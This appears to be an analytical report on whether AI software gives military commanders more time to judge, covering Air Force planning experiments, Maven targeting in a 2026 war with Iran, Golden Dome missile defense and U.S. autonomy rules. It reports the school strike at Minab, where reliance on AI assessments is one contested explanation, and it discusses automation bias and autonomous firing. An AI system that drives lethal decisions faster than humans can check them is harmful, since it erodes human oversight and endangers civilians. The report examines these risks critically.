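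The new settings had quick results. Over three days, fighters shot down unidentified objects over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. Better data sharing would have helped with the last one. NORAD detected a contact about 70 miles north of the border at 4:45 p.m. Eastern time on February 11 and sent F-15s from Portland, Oregon. They arrived at 7:04, close to dark, and could not find it. Ground radars in that area had no data link to the fighters, so they could not point the pilots' sensors at the target. Then the radar operators lost the contact. Hours later an intermittent contact, probably the same object, appeared farther east, and an F-16 shot it down the next afternoon.

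VanHerck assessed that none of the three objects posed a military threat. Dalton said they flew at altitudes where they might endanger airliners, and that the President had acted out of caution because nobody could say what they were. One of these unidentified objects was shot down after about a day, although the balloon, which officials knew was Chinese and spying, had flown for a week. VanHerck had argued that seeing more, and seeing it earlier, gives leaders calmer choices. Yet within days of suddenly seeing more, NORAD was firing missiles at objects it could not identify. The political uproar over the balloon probably mattered more than the radar settings, but a real alert system will also have to work under that kind of political pressure.

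### Drones that carry their own weapons

On March 23, 2023, VanHerck told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the future of homeland defense would look "vastly different". He expected it to include autonomous and unmanned air and sea platforms with sensors and "effectors that are kinetic and non-kinetic", as The Watch quoted him. An effector is something that acts on a target, such as a missile or a jammer. C4ISRNET's *Autonomous tech can help keep US homeland safe, NORAD’s VanHerck says* reported the remarks along with a Pentagon budget plan that included $1.8 billion for AI.

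This can fit with the claim that humans decide. "Autonomous" may mean only that a boat steers itself for weeks, reports what it finds and waits for a person to approve a shot, but nothing in the quoted remarks limits it to that. A platform with its own sensors and weapons could in principle identify a target, choose a response and fire, so that one machine would do all three human jobs. This would be most tempting in a place like the Arctic, where a crewless vessel may lose contact with headquarters just as a missile passes. VanHerck's assurances in 2021 were about software that recommends moves to commanders days ahead, so they don't settle what a drone should do when nobody can reach it.

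### Supporting a shield that can't cover everything

President Trump began Golden Dome, a homeland missile-defense program, by executive order in January 2025, after VanHerck had retired. The Washington Times (2025) reported that VanHerck, speaking at its Golden Dome event that May, called a comprehensive missile shield essential but repeated what he had said in office, that defending every inch of the country was neither possible nor affordable.

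His position on hypersonic weapons changed more. In April 2022 he said that defending the homeland against hypersonic weapons that arrive on a path like a ballistic missile's was not his task and would not be in the future, because deterring them was the job of nuclear forces. Hypersonic cruise missiles were his responsibility. By May 2025 he was arguing for more defenses and described his past ability to stop a hypersonic weapon as "near zero," according to The Washington Times' *Ex-NORAD commander underscores challenges facing Trump's push*. He argued that strategic stability was eroding as China gained the means to threaten the United States. He still called warning and attack assessment his most important work at NORAD, because it lets the government and the nuclear forces survive.

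If a shield can't cover everything, some attacks will get through. TWZ's *Homeland Needs To Be Able To Survive A "Punch In The Nose"* reported VanHerck's view that the country must be able to take a blow and "come out swinging". This is a form of deterrence by denial, since a strike would achieve little. He made a similar point in 2022, when he said that a good response to a hurricane also shows rivals how well the country recovers. Resilience depends less on software than the rest of his program does, because spare power and a repair crew help a port even if every alert fails.

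It also helps against attacks that a missile shield would not detect. In September 2025 VanHerck cited Spiderweb, Ukraine's operation using drones hidden in trucks to hit bombers deep inside Russia. He said that stopping a similar attack in America would take everyone from local police to the intelligence agencies. Spiderweb makes the Congressional Budget Office's truck bomb example, which Karako had dismissed as thinking from 1995, seem less dated.

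VanHerck now has commercial interests in this field. The National Defense University's *VanHerck, Glen* describes him as head of his own advisory firm and a strategic adviser to several companies. D-Fend Solutions (2025), which sells technology for taking control of hostile drones, announced in October 2025 that he had joined its advisory board. In the same month he joined the board of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defense. The Washington Examiner's *Former Northern Command leader warns of ‘incredible gaps’ in homeland defense* quotes him as saying that energy companies, ports and transportation firms, all likely customers for D-Fend, have to defend themselves against drones. He held most of these views in uniform, so the jobs don't explain them, but they are a reason to want independent tests of his claim that the technology already exists.

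### One data layer and one trigger

At a September 2025 event transcribed in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Golden Clouds* (2025), VanHerck said Golden Dome should be built on a common data layer. Every sensor would send its data there, software would combine the data, and each user's application would pull out what that user needs. The existing command system for ground-based interceptors would stay in place, sending its sensors' data to the layer and receiving data from other sensors.

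He contrasted this with connecting every system to every other one, which he called unrealistic. The arithmetic supports him. His operations center had 14 systems that did not share data. Linking each pair directly takes

**14 × 13 ÷ 2 = 91 connections**

while a common layer takes 14. A fifteenth system would need 14 more direct links, or one more link to the layer.

The layer can also spread mistakes. If one sensor reports a false track, every application may pull it, and several commands could then appear to confirm the track when they are all repeating one error. VanHerck wanted copies of the data in many places so that the system would survive an attack, but copying data doesn't correct errors in it.

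Riki Ellison, the alliance's founder, asked him how one human could stay in the loop with so much data coming in. VanHerck said that companies already offer "kill chain automation", software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it. He imagined simultaneous attacks on satellites and on the ground, some with hypersonic weapons, and defenses in orbit and on land. No human could process all that in real time, he said, so software would have to recommend which threats to deal with first. "Ultimately, though, the human needs to make the decision on pulling the trigger," he added, "based on those recommendations."

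In 2021, VanHerck said that humans make all the decisions. He was discussing alerts that arrive days before a launch, when a commander can ask for another satellite pass or wait until morning. By 2025, he was talking about weapons already on their way, and he reserved only the final decision for a person, after software had interpreted the data and ranked the responses. In his answer, he did not say how long the person would have to decide or what they could check the ranking against.

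## 2025 and 2026: Human judgment when AI speeds military decisions

Suppose an intelligence officer spends ten minutes on each report, eight sorting data and two judging what the data mean. If software does the sorting, the officer can spend all ten minutes judging each report and finish six an hour, or keep spending two minutes on each and finish thirty. VanHerck's argument depends on something close to the first choice, since leaders gain decision space only if nobody fills the saved time with more work. In 2025 and 2026 the U.S. military tested such software with its planners and then used it in a war, so there is now some evidence about how the saved time is used.

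### The Air Force times its planners

In 2020, Will Roper was not satisfied with the planning software from an Air Force project. In 2025, the same project ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025 with air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. In a simulated battle, they had to identify their options for each thing they encountered, such as attacking or resupplying it, and what the rules allowed. They began with their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with software that four companies and an Air Force team had written during the event. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reported that the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the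 people had alone, with errors about on par with theirs.

In round numbers, ten problems at seven minutes each take 70 minutes, and twenty problems at one minute each take 20. The 50 minutes saved could go to thought, as VanHerck hoped, but seven times as many problems would use up the whole gain. The figures also don't separate time spent processing data from time spent deciding. If the software mainly reduced the time spent deciding, it did the opposite of what VanHerck promised. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, since the round without software came first.

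The third experiment, in September 2025, tested whether software could draft whole plans. Six companies and an Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. A typical problem was getting a bomber to its target by one of several routes, each with different risks and different needs for refueling and jamming. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gave these initial results:

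| | Time to produce options | Options that were viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 19 minutes | 48% |
| Software | under one minute | 97% for the best tools |

The Air Force described the software as "up to 90% faster". A 90% cut from 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes, so that figure and "under one minute" probably describe different tools or tasks. The 97% is the best software's score, while the 48% describes people in general, so it would be fairer to compare people with the average tool. Still, trained planners produced unusable options about half the time, which left plenty for software to improve.

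A plan in this test could be valid if the aircraft had enough fuel and could arrive on time, even if it misread the enemy. In VanHerck's bomber example, software could draft twenty valid plans to intercept bombers that were only on an exercise. The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff announced airfield closures manually. Henley mentions no attempt to feed the software false data.

High reliability also makes bad options easier to miss. A planner who has to throw out half the options learns to check every one, but checking feels like a waste of time when 97 in 100 are good. Automation bias can grow out of sensible experience in this way. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part as a skeptic and came to trust the tools, called some of their plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Treating the plans as a starting point is healthy, but somebody needs time to fix the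 other 20%.

### A thousand targets in a day

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources, helps staff identify targets and ranks them in a list. *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown's CSET (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), credits the system with letting 20 soldiers do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026 every combatant command had licenses for it, including the one VanHerck used to lead.

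The Army's example shows a smaller staff. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, the gain appeared as volume. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets come to one every 86 seconds. That is the pace of the strikes, and the time for reviewing each target depends on how many teams share the work:

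**review time per target = 86 seconds × number of teams working in parallel**

| Teams working around the clock | Review time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | about 29 minutes |
| 100 | about 2 hours 24 minutes |

If checking a target against a new satellite image takes 30 minutes, 21 teams could just keep up. Planners may also have prepared many targets before the war, giving reviewers more time. But a single commander approving every strike would have 86 seconds for each, even working around the clock, no matter how many teams there were. Without knowing how many teams and approvers there were, outsiders can't tell whether Maven gave anyone more time to judge. The pace does show that much of Maven's speed was used to carry out more strikes, which is a different use from the early, peaceful options VanHerck described.

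On February 28, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Agahi presents the strike as an example of what happens when people rely on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence.

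The public evidence on what caused the strike is not settled. Newsweek found that press reports citing U.S. officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

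Several of these accounts could be true at once. If an old record listed the school as a military building, the software may have processed it as intended, and Palantir's denial would be narrowly correct. Someone with a recent image and half an hour might still have noticed a school. VanHerck wanted software to deliver existing information sooner, which would not have helped if the intelligence on Minab was out of date.

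### What a person can check before approving

Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote on X on March 11, 2026, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. His assurance is close to the one VanHerck gave in 2021, but it applies to strikes.

Critics raised this point on September 16 at a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognize a wrong recommendation in time to stop it, and cited Ukraine, where AI has cut some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda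 Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that this speed makes it hard to establish afterward whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

Cooper and the critics can both be right, because he described who has authority and they asked what that person could know. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions later, which is a more practical test than the degree of autonomy. He said that small changes in input can make statistical software produce very different outputs, and that it is hard to reconstruct why a complex system recommended something. An investigator at Minab would need to reconstruct this to choose between the competing accounts.

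The CSET study is more favorable to the technology, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco share many of these worries. They warn that leaders who see how fast the software works may cut the people and time that hard judgments still need. Staff may also skip their own checks because they assume the software has already cross-checked everything. The software's confidence figures can also be high when it is wrong.

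Their first safeguard is to limit language models to narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of documents that the military can release to allies. They also want training and certification for operators, interfaces that counter automation bias, and continuous testing, with retraining for both software and people. These would help, but a minimum review time would address the pressure to hurry more directly. Commanders could also plant false targets in exercises and count how many the reviewers catch.

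The study doesn't settle how to use the time saved. Planning a day of air strikes takes 72 hours under the current American system. Assigning aircraft and crews takes 12 to 18 of those hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could reduce that to a few hours, including human review. They expect this to free people for judgment, but they also want to reconsider the 72-hour schedule. Planners can't use the saved hours to think if the Air Force cuts them from the schedule, so VanHerck's two meanings of decision superiority still conflict.

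### Missile defense in seconds

In December 2023, near the end of VanHerck's command, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. According to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026), the base detected the drones but could not determine their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. The base had plenty of warning but very little decision space because it lacked usable options.

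A large missile attack presents the opposite difficulty. Golden Dome, the shield VanHerck supports, is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. If an enemy launched 200 missiles at once and each burned for three minutes, one person approving every shot would have 0.9 seconds per missile. Adding teams would help less than it would with Maven, because an interceptor that one team assigns to a missile is no longer available to the others, so some person or system has to plan all the assignments together.

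The best argument for automatic response is that waiting for a person may mean losing the chance to intercept a missile. Automatic response also has precedents. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that since the 1980s the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems have been able to engage incoming missiles automatically when operators turn that mode on.

Gen. Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move toward more automation as the threat accelerates. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported the same month that senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in the system. Guetlein's position allows more automation than VanHerck's from a year earlier, which kept the decision to fire with a human. In a raid of 200 missiles, a human could approve a complete defense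 plan but could hardly approve each shot.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support the program and accept that it needs automation, but they object that Guetlein described a slider "without deciding who moves it". Someone has to determine that the threat has accelerated, and an enemy that learns what triggers the change could provoke it on purpose. They want the government to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel's Home Front Command does. There, a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds with no human involved. The comparison works less well for the consequences than for the preparation, because a false siren sends people to a shelter, while a false launch alert in orbit could send an interceptor after a rocket carrying another country's satellite.

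The first large Golden Dome tests focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, as Lt. Gen. Brian Gibson explained in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). A link can carry a target's position to an interceptor without establishing who may order the shot. Gopalaswamy and Dant reviewed the program's contract awards and found none for the rule that connects target data to the authority to fire.

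### The nuclear warning

VanHerck's argument should apply better to nuclear early warning. The President has only one decision to make, in under ten minutes, so nobody can use an extra minute saved by AI on a thousand more targets, and it could go to deliberation instead.

Agahi describes several ways AI could help. It could combine satellite and radar data faster than analysts can, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is looking into. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software to remove false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect malfunctioning sensors. Detecting malfunctions is especially attractive because faulty equipment has caused nuclear false alarms before.

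All of these address whether a missile is really there. Agahi mainly objects that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that the software may lack. A missile test and an attack can look alike in their first seconds, and records of past launches come overwhelmingly from tests and space flights. As in the invented false-alarm example, better sensors remove technical mistakes but not mistakes about intention.

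Automation bias could be worse here too. An officer who has watched the software dismiss hundreds of false tracks will find it hard to overrule it when it confirms a track as real, especially while the President is waiting on the line. AI would support VanHerck's claim if it gave that officer independent evidence and a little more time to question it, but a single confident verdict that just arrived sooner would mostly add pressure.

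### What the rules require

The main American rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The 2023 version appears to be still in force. Oliverio cited it on September 16, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new one since.

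The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop. According to definitions quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Once activated, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human input, although the operator can override it. The directive permits both. When the Pentagon revised it, the official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

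At a missile battery beside an air base, for example, having a human in the loop means that an officer approves each interceptor before launch. Under the directive, an officer could instead judge that an attack is likely and that no airliners are near, turn on the automatic mode, and watch. The human judgment may then come an hour before the shot. Guetlein's wartime automation could therefore comply with current policy, while VanHerck's human on the trigger would exceed what it requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the original directive nor the revision makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it.

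The rule may also not cover the software VanHerck cared about most. The Department of Defense directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably doesn't apply to a program that issues warnings or ranks targets for a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring programs like Maven closer to being covered by the rules for weapons, but a warning tool that monitors parking lots might still be excluded.

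Congress may add requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill that would require the Pentagon to build in ways for operators to supervise and stop these systems, keep records of how they select targets, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft bars AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon but would apparently still allow software that only assesses a warning. The bill may not pass. It would rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

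Restrictions set by companies are not a dependable substitute. Liang reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in early 2026 after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Congressional auditors also reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).
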